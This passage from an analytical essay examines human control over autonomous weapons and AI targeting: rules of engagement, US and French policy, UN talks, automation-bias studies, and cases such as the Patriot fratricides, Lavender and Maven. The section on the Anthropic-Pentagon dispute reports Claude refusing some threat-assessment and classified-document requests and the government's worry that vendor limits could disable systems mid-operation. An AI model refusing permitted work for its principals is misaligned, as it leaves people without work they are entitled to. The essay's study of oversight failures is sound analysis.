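The 2021 opinion left out decision-support systems. The same committee addressed them in January 2025, in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. Under the 2025 opinion, software may inform a decision, but people must evaluate the risks and decide whether to accept them, and their decisions must remain subordinate to the command's assessment of the situation.

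The most useful addition is a right for commanders and operators to decide differently from the machine. They must be able to rely on their own assessment, experience and intuition, and on discussion with their staff. An army must recognise their doubts as legitimate even if the only ground is that the machine's output conflicts with their intuition. A commander who has doubts should check the output whenever possible.

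The right depends on skills that soldiers can lose. The committee wants them to keep learning the fundamentals of their jobs and to practise recognising when an AI function is degraded or insufficient. An officer who has never found a target without the software has little to compare its suggestions with.

But the committee also wants tools that can propose reliable "instinctive solutions" when a decision-maker is overloaded, and it accepts that some tasks must be automatic during a saturation attack. An overloaded commander probably cannot use the right to disagree. The committee does not say how an army should treat an officer who wrongly overrules the software. Most officers will learn to agree with the software if they risk their careers only by overruling it.

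### Rules of engagement for a weapon

A mission framework has to include ROE that the weapon can apply, but rules built around hostile intent and self-defence are poorly suited to uncrewed weapons. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a paper for the US Army War College, recommends adapting American ROE to autonomous weapons. Controls would become stricter as autonomy increases, and weapons without a radio link could make only limited responses under strict conditions programmed in advance.

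The table gives an invented set of such rules for a drone that hunts rocket launchers.

| Limit | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Attack only two listed models of launcher, and never people on foot | The drone does not have to judge whether somebody is surrendering |
| Area | Attack only inside a box of 4 square kilometres, and not within 500 metres of the clinic | The staff can study the whole box beforehand |
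| Duration | Attack only between 06:00 and 06:30 | The staff's information is still fresh |
| Communications | Attack only while the link works, and otherwise fly to a holding area | Somebody can call off the attack |

Area and duration reinforce each other. Suppose the drone looks once at every vehicle it meets and mistakes a fraction *e* of the civilian ones for launchers. If there are *d* civilian vehicles per square kilometre at the start and another *r* arrive per square kilometre each hour, the expected number of mistakes over an area *A* and a time *t* is:

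mistakes = e × A × (d + r × t)

If the classifier has an error rate of 1 per cent, and each square kilometre contains five vehicles with two more arriving every hour, the expected number of mistakes is 0.24 for the box in the table. It rises to 11 if the same classifier searches 100 square kilometres for three hours.

The rule on communications needs the most care. French joint doctrine, appended to the 2021 opinion of the Ministry of Defence's committee, allows a commander to cut the link on purpose, for instance to keep a weapon hidden. After an unintended break, the weapon must keep strictly to the last framework it received. It may have to return or go on standby, but it can keep attacking if that framework permits attacks. The ROE therefore have to state whether the weapon may still attack after losing the link.

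The drafters should also decide how to treat actions the rules do not mention, because the Sanremo and American conventions differ on this. A soldier fills such gaps with common sense, but for a weapon it would be safer to treat anything unmentioned as forbidden. Any rewritten ROE should specify who may activate the weapon, who must watch it, how many weapons one person may supervise, and who can extend the time limit.

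All of these limits are orders that a government can relax. Bell recalls that the rules of naval warfare before 1914 required warships to stop and search merchant ships and to make sure their crews were safe before sinking them. Submarines were vulnerable on the surface, so in February 1915 Germany began to sink Allied merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. More than 1,100 civilians died on the *Lusitania* that May. Germany held back for a time, then resumed in 1917. The United States had supported the treaties that tried to restore the old rules, but it waged the same kind of submarine campaign against Japan in the Second World War. Bell expects countries with autonomous weapons to feel similar pressure to loosen their restrictions when they fight a strong enemy.

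### Four conditions for a real check

A human check is real only if it has a good chance of stopping an attack that would break the law or the ROE. Evidence of the problem has to reach the person, who has to understand what it means and how far to trust the system that supplied it. The person must also have time to act while the weapon can still be recalled, and must be free to refuse, with the authority to make that refusal take effect.

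They overlap with earlier lists. Hepworth and colleagues identify four common elements of meaningful human control in the literature: trained operators with clear information, a means of intervening in time, a thoroughly tested system and a framework for accountability. Testing and accountability are valuable but aren't part of the check itself, because testing reduces the number of bad attacks the check has to catch and accountability mostly comes afterwards. The test includes authority to refuse because of the French committee's right to disagree. Without that right, even a well-informed officer cannot intervene.

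A failure of any one condition is enough to defeat the check, so the probabilities multiply:

P(stop) = P(information) × P(understanding) × P(time) × P(refusal)

Each factor is the probability that one condition holds, given that the earlier conditions hold. If all four factors are 90 per cent, the check stops about 66 per cent of unlawful attacks. If the reviewer has enough time in one case out of ten and the other three factors are 100 per cent, the check stops 10 per cent. Better screens or more training would then raise that figure only if they also saved time.

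The test applies to a specific decision by a specific person. Even if no decision at the moment of firing passes the test, one made an hour earlier can, provided it covered the facts that matter.

### A ship's defensive gun

A gun such as the Phalanx needs no further order to fire once the crew has switched it to automatic. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. The operator sees a track on a screen, with its speed, height and direction. If the track is a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, the operator has the authority to stop the gun and possibly the training to suspect a mistake, but hardly any time to find out, so the operator's supervision fails as a check on individual shots.

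The captain's decision to switch the gun to automatic can meet the requirements for human judgment and control. The captain knows where the ship is, whether an attack is likely and which friendly aircraft are nearby. The captain also understands what the gun will shoot at, has minutes or hours to decide, and can refuse. The assessment remains valid as long as these conditions last. If the ship moves under a busy air route or launches its own helicopter, the captain has to decide again, and the ROE could require this.

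Amoroso and Tamburrini permit such guns at L4, where a supervisor can abort. They acknowledge that some defensive functions may be too fast for people to follow, and suggest a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles. The colours would give the supervisor more information and a better understanding of it, but no more time to act. If nobody can abort in time, the gun is in practice operating at L5, which they never allow. Their exception is easier to defend by arguing that the captain made the check earlier.

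### A loitering munition over a wide area

A loitering munition, such as Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy NG, is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. Suppose a commander sends one to search 100 square kilometres for three hours, with no radio link after launch.

At launch, the commander has time, understands the target profile and can refuse, but lacks enough information. The staff cannot study 100 square kilometres as closely as four, and much of what matters has not happened yet. A column of refugees, for example, may set out in the second hour. The earlier calculation gave 11 expected mistakes for a search of this size, and one is enough for a munition with a single warhead to kill the wrong people. Nobody can check anything after launch, so the mission fails the test.

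The commander could fix this in two ways. The first is to shrink the box and shorten the flight, which would make the information at launch good enough, especially if the target is distinctive, such as a large radar on an empty plain. The second is to keep the link and require an operator to approve each attack. The operator would need live video sharp enough to show who is near the target, and the munition would have to keep circling until the operator decided. If the enemy jams the link, the munition should abort the attack. Militaries will resist this rule, because jamming is one of the main reasons for making the weapon autonomous.

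Meaningful human command would not fix the problem in the original mission, because a weapon that cannot recognise refugees will not apply the commander's intent to them, however clearly he states it.

### An officer with a list of targets

In the third case, software proposes 60 buildings as targets, each with a label and a score, and an officer has two hours to approve them. No weapon acts by itself. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, this is L2 if the officer chooses among alternatives and L3 if the officer only approves or rejects them. Since the targets may be new to everyone on the staff, L3 would fall outside the exception Amoroso and Tamburrini make for planned attacks.

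For each building, the officer needs the evidence behind the label, the age of that evidence, any evidence against the label, and what the staff knows about the people inside. A score of 87 includes none of this. The hardest problem is evidence that never reaches the screen, as in Davidovic's example of the police officer who left out the video. One way to examine this condition is to ask the officer what fact would have led them to refuse, then check whether the software would have displayed it.

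Understanding the score means knowing what it measures and how often buildings with that score turn out to be something else. An officer with two hours to review 60 buildings has two minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm a launch site the officer already knows, but it is far too little for an apartment block. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which makes short reviews worse. The simplest remedy is a shorter list, which a commander can order.

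Authority to refuse a target includes the power to send it back for more evidence. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces gives its officers a right to decide differently, but such a right means little if superiors count approvals per shift, or if a target that one officer rejects later goes to a colleague without the reasons for the rejection. The record of a refusal should be passed on with the target.

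An approval also goes out of date, so if hours pass before the aircraft arrives, somebody has to check the building again.

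## What governments and treaty negotiations demand of the human

An officer who has two hours to approve 60 buildings as targets is not really checking them, but may still be complying with government policy. Most official texts describe the human's role in a short phrase, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" or "context-appropriate human involvement". The texts also differ in how binding they are. A Pentagon directive binds the department until it is replaced, a strategy sets priorities, and a press statement is not binding.

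### Directive 3000.09

The main American text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

That duty falls on the people who design and buy weapons. Users have a separate duty to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the applicable ROE. Neither duty specifies when a person must judge or whether the judgment must concern a particular attack. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, pointed out that the 2023 version again did not clarify "appropriate levels", and Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the revision a missed opportunity to clear up old ambiguities. American diplomats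 have defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. That is true of a ship's gun and a loitering munition, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon has not set a level for each.

The directive's definitions are more precise. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than every tank of a given model. A drone that may attack any launcher of two listed models is therefore autonomous, however small the area it is confined to. Some homing missiles that find their target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target, so the same missile could fall into either class depending on how the crew uses it.

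Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment change substantially. This partly covers retrained classifiers, although somebody has to decide whether the change is substantial. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, would require the Secretary to give notice of such waivers.

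The three cases from the discussion of human control show how much the directive leaves open. The ship's defensive gun needs no senior review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. The loitering munition would need that review. It must complete its attack within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, or stop or ask the operator for further input. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so three hours over 100 square kilometres could comply if that is what the commander intended. The list of 60 buildings probably falls outside the directive, which does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor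 data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

Horowitz, whose office led the revision, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It mainly requires senior officials to review a new autonomous weapon twice and engineers to test it.

### Whether the directive is still in force

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 raised doubts about the human-judgment requirement, but the requirement appears to remain in force. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes the strategy's aim of "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon also decided that month to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, and implied that it would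 reassess earlier restraints. Human Rights Watch read the strategy as apparently dropping the requirement. But omitting a phrase from a strategy does not repeal a directive, and the President would probably not have ordered an update of the directive in June if it had lapsed in January.

He gave that order on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Defense Secretary, had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and must review it every year. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable.

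NSPM-11 has no standard of human judgment of its own. In it, President Trump criticises rival countries for using military AI with little regard for appropriate human oversight, but he does not say how much is appropriate. NSPM-11 defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A commander who learns of a mistaken strike afterwards and grounds the drones has arguably taken corrective action, so the definition does not guarantee that anyone can stop the attack itself. The passage on commanders' accountability concerns free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not mention the law of war.

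A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the order, fearing that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Tan argued in July that the definitions needed an update but not an overhaul. It is uncertain whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply.

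Even an unchanged directive depends on people to carry it out. The directive requires AI in weapons to conform to the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on that strategy in October. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026, and that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. The GAO also surveyed officials from ten projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey does not establish a breach of the directive. But the directive does require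 a monitoring regime for autonomous weapons that need senior review before they are fielded.

The Pentagon is creating a command for such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on its timetable in December, two months after Hegseth proposed the command.

### The targeting doctrine and the human in the loop

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which describes how the American military services together decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg journalists read it, and NDTV published their report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

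A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The human would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The chapter adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These passages are forecasts and authorise no weapon, but they matter because staffs plan, train and buy equipment with such a document in mind.

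Other parts of the doctrine are more cautious. They warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and accept that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas which call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but they do not supply those guidelines. An appendix makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for compliance with the law of war and the ROE, whatever automated tool they use. The doctrine therefore makes clear who answers for an attack, but not what that person must have examined beforehand. The revision, which also adds material on reducing civilian harm, came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, though Bloomberg could not tell whether the doctrine reflected lessons from that war.

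When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This sounds stricter than the directive, which allows the department to field weapons that do both. Both can be true if the official was describing current AI systems and the directive covers what the department may build. The official's statement also holds only if guns such as the Phalanx don't count as AI. The official did not define "critical" either. If approving a search area is the only critical decision, a weapon could make every later choice alone.

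### Hegseth on rules of engagement

Hegseth has also attacked the rules that people are supposed to check. In September 2025 he told senior officers at Quantico, Virginia, that American forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement", and promised troops more authority. He argues, as do many veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan, that cautious rules written far from the fighting endanger soldiers and let enemies escape.

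Looser ROE leave the law unchanged but change the assessment of compliance, because the restrictions that governments add are often the easiest to apply. An order against causing any foreseeable collateral damage, or against bombing bridges, needs little interpretation. Without such an order, the commander has to judge whether the harm would be excessive. Looser rules let a soldier use more of his own judgment. With an autonomous weapon, they leave more decisions to the software unless the planners write new limits into the mission.

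### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a long dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks. In negotiations over a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's restriction on weapons by arguing that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon answered that a private company should not be able to constrain military action. In court, the government also argued that the restrictions left commanders unsure how they could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation. The court record describes Claude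 refusing some requests that involved threat assessments and classified documents, according to *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative news site PJ Media.

In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the cases have had different results so far.

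In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her remark that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that she ruled in August that the designation was "illegal and baseless". The statute in that case defines a supply-chain risk narrowly, as the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert government systems.

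The second statute covers any person who could disrupt or manipulate the technology. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but held that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, according to PJ Media, she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

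After that ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in work for the department. Lin's order remained in effect, other federal agencies could still use Claude, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Under it, no company may have the ability to block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower. It concerns companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, and agencies may grant waivers for up to a year.

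The Pentagon has a good argument that rules of war don't belong in a supplier's contract. Contract terms can be confidential, differ between suppliers and end with the contract, and voters have no say in them. Commanders also need to know before an operation whether their software will work. Anthropic's claim about reliability is a separate question for testers. The term "any lawful use" restricts an autonomous weapon only as far as the law does, and whether IHL requires a person to evaluate each attack is unsettled. If it does, Anthropic's restriction on weapons added little to the law, but if it doesn't, a fully autonomous weapon can be a lawful use.

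### France, Britain, China, Russia and Israel

France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons, as its defence ethics committee narrowly defined them. In 2022 it joined Germany and several other European states in proposing that all states adopt a similar distinction. States would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. French policy does not require the command to approve each attack by weapons in the second category.

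British policy from 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand, so the British phrase is about as flexible as the American one. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian-language news item from 72news.ru, mentions in one line a Financial Times report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war. This is thin evidence, and such a change would not necessarily break the 2022 policy, since a weapon that chooses its targets within limits set by a person can already comply with it.

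China has spoken in favour of banning a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. Its 2018 paper for the UN talks listed five features of these weapons: they are lethal, operate without any human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with an off switch would therefore fall outside the definition. China has since distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which match this description, from "acceptable" ones that remain under human control.

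Russia agrees that humans should keep control, but insists that each state may decide what form the control takes and that existing law is sufficient. It considers direct control by an operator only one possible form. Israel also considers existing IHL adequate. It prefers to speak of human judgment, which people can exercise when they design, test and plan the use of a weapon as well as when they fire it. Under either position, a state could field the loitering munition from the earlier example and maintain that people were in charge.

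### From the guiding principles to a draft text

States have negotiated over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, international humanitarian law continues to apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. "Human-machine interaction" may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, as long as it ensures compliance with the law. Russia and the United States could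 both accept the principles because a state may choose the stage at which its people interact with the machine.

A group of government experts then worked on the elements of a possible agreement. A 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgment", the term the United States and Israel prefer, with "control", the term most supporters of a treaty want. The draft also listed measures that would make the phrase more concrete, such as limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. A state that applied such limits strictly would be safer than one that only had an officer watching a screen. But the draft contained no figures, and "context-appropriate" lets each state decide how strict the limits should be.

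By the autumn of 2026 the experts had reached consensus on elements of an instrument, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). They had not decided whether it would be legally binding.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

That question went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November after overnight talks. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, says about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. According to the Guardian, as summarised in LB.ua's Ukrainian report *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження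 автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Russia obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the talks. Ukraine, which has more reason than most countries to want such weapons, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol.

The conference agreed on a weaker mandate. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and may recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

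The ICRC regretted the outcome and asked states to find a way to act on a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which 163 of them had supported in a committee of the UN General Assembly the month before. The General Assembly does not need consensus, so a large majority could start a treaty there, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons could then stay outside it. Within the convention, those countries take part but can block anything they dislike. The campaigners' impatience is understandable after more than a decade of talks, but Nakamitsu also has a point, because the parties had never before agreed to develop an instrument.

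### Does any text require a person to assess each attack?

On this question the national policies and the UN texts are closer together than the public arguments suggest.

| Text | What it requires of people | Must a person assess each attack? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Design weapons that allow appropriate judgment, and use them with care and within the law and ROE | No |
| US memorandum NSPM-11 (2026) | Keep AI systems controllable and respect the chain of command | No |
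| US targeting doctrine (2026) | Commanders answer for compliance with the law and ROE | Not in the passages Bloomberg reported |
| Pentagon statement to Bloomberg (2026) | Keep a human in the loop for critical operational decisions | Only if every attack counts as critical |
| French committee's guidelines (2021) | Assess the situation and set a framework for each mission | No |
| British policy (2022) | Context-appropriate involvement | No |
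| UN guiding principles (2019) | Retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons | No |
| UN experts' draft (2025) | Context-appropriate judgment and control | No |

China's proposed ban would not require it either, since it covers only weapons that nobody can stop.

The ICRC's own proposal comes closest. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Under the ban, a person would have to select the target for any weapon aimed at people. An autonomous weapon could still attack a rocket launcher and kill its crew if its use met the other restrictions.

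Amodei's condition that humans make the final decision to use force would go further than any text in the table, because it covers launchers as well as people. But a human can make the final decision without making an assessment. The officer with 60 buildings would satisfy the condition by approving each one based on a label and a score.

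## Whether people can still check at the speed and volume of AI targeting

A rule that a person must approve each attack protects civilians only if those people sometimes refuse. Researchers have measured how readily people reject bad advice about simulated targets, and the check has failed in several real wars. The evidence is weaker than the public argument might suggest, because most of the experiments used students or members of the public, and much of what is known about recent operations comes from unnamed officials.

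### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a tractor that software has labelled a launcher. Psychologists call this an error of commission. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an officer who sees no alert beside a building may assume that the software has checked it.

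More reliable software can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has checked 500 labels and found them all correct has little reason to check the next one carefully.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice from software, which is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. Training that only taught officers to distrust software would make this error more likely.

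### Experiments on identifying enemies

*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) asked participants to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Nobody chose person C without AI advice, but 35 per cent did when told that an AI had named C. One of them explained that "artificial intelligence does not lie". *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms, those with a little more were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

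Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's responses were random.

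| Experiment | Participants | Correct at first | Correct after the robot disagreed | Changed their identification when the robot disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 135 | 72.1% | 53.8% | 58.3% |
| Online | 423 | 65.0% | 41.3% | 67.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. But the participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task hard. Someone who barely remembers a picture and believes the robot is competent has a fair reason to change an answer. So the results are better evidence about people who cannot check the machine than about people who can but don't bother.

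In a May 2025 survey, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a task in which they could check a recommendation for themselves. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

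In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

The researchers think West Point's training may explain the gap, but they did not test this. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but people who are guessing still have good reason to take advice.

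Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The number of trials is roughly what the design would produce if nobody had removed those in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start, so the 45 per cent may include trials in which cadets were already right and had nothing to change.

Cadets rarely followed bad advice when they could compare the aircraft with a guide, while most of Holbrook's participants deferred to it when they had only their memory. The tasks and participants were too different for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that a reviewer needs the drone footage as well as the score. Neither experiment resembles a long shift, and the cadets finished the whole survey in a median of 12 minutes. The cadet survey also could not measure errors of omission.

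### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Official inquiries established most of what went wrong. In the Tornado's case, the Patriot software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic friend-or-foe signal. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

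The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only a handful of ballistic missiles at targets the Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a tiny misclassification rate was likely to produce a false alarm.

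### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had at one point marked up to 37,000 people as suspects and that it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

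The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Researchers also disagree about the 20 seconds. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats such approvals as documented cases in which a human is present but not in control. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably incorrect. Relying on a later Washington Post investigation, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement.

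The army's use of Lavender in its intelligence work is therefore established, but the length of the reviews and the error rate remain allegations. Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, the human check may have been weak, because a commander who lowers the required confidence puts more civilians on the list before any analyst sees it.

### The arithmetic of review

Taking the reported figures as an example, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. A team of 20 people, each working eight hours a day, would finish in under two days at the faster rate and in about 39 days at the slower one. An army in a hurry has a reason to prefer the faster rate, and software that produces names more quickly adds to the pressure to review them quickly.

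The next table starts from 37,000 names, of which 3,700 are wrong, matching the 10 per cent error rate that Abraham's sources alleged. The reviewers' accuracy rates are invented, and for simplicity the reviewers never reject a correct name.

| Wrong names the reviewers catch | Wrong names they approve | Share of approved names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,700 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 3,330 | 9.1% |
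| 50% | 1,850 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 370 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 37 | 0.1% |

A reviewer who only confirms that a target is male will catch the women on the list but miss every civilian man. That could easily mean a low catch rate, near the top of the table. Even reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the errors still approve attacks on 370 people who should not be on the list, and the death toll could be higher if the strikes also hit their families or neighbours.

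Careful reviewers will also reject some correct names. If they reject 5 per cent of the correct names, they will remove 1,665 lawful targets from the list. Commanders will notice these errors much sooner than wrong approvals, because a militant who was wrongly rejected as a target may attack again, while nobody may ever establish that a man who was killed was a civilian.

### Maven and the Iran war

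The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images and intercepted signals, and helps staff to find targets and plan attacks. Kahn and colleagues report that when the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven earlier, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

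The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process information quickly and that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

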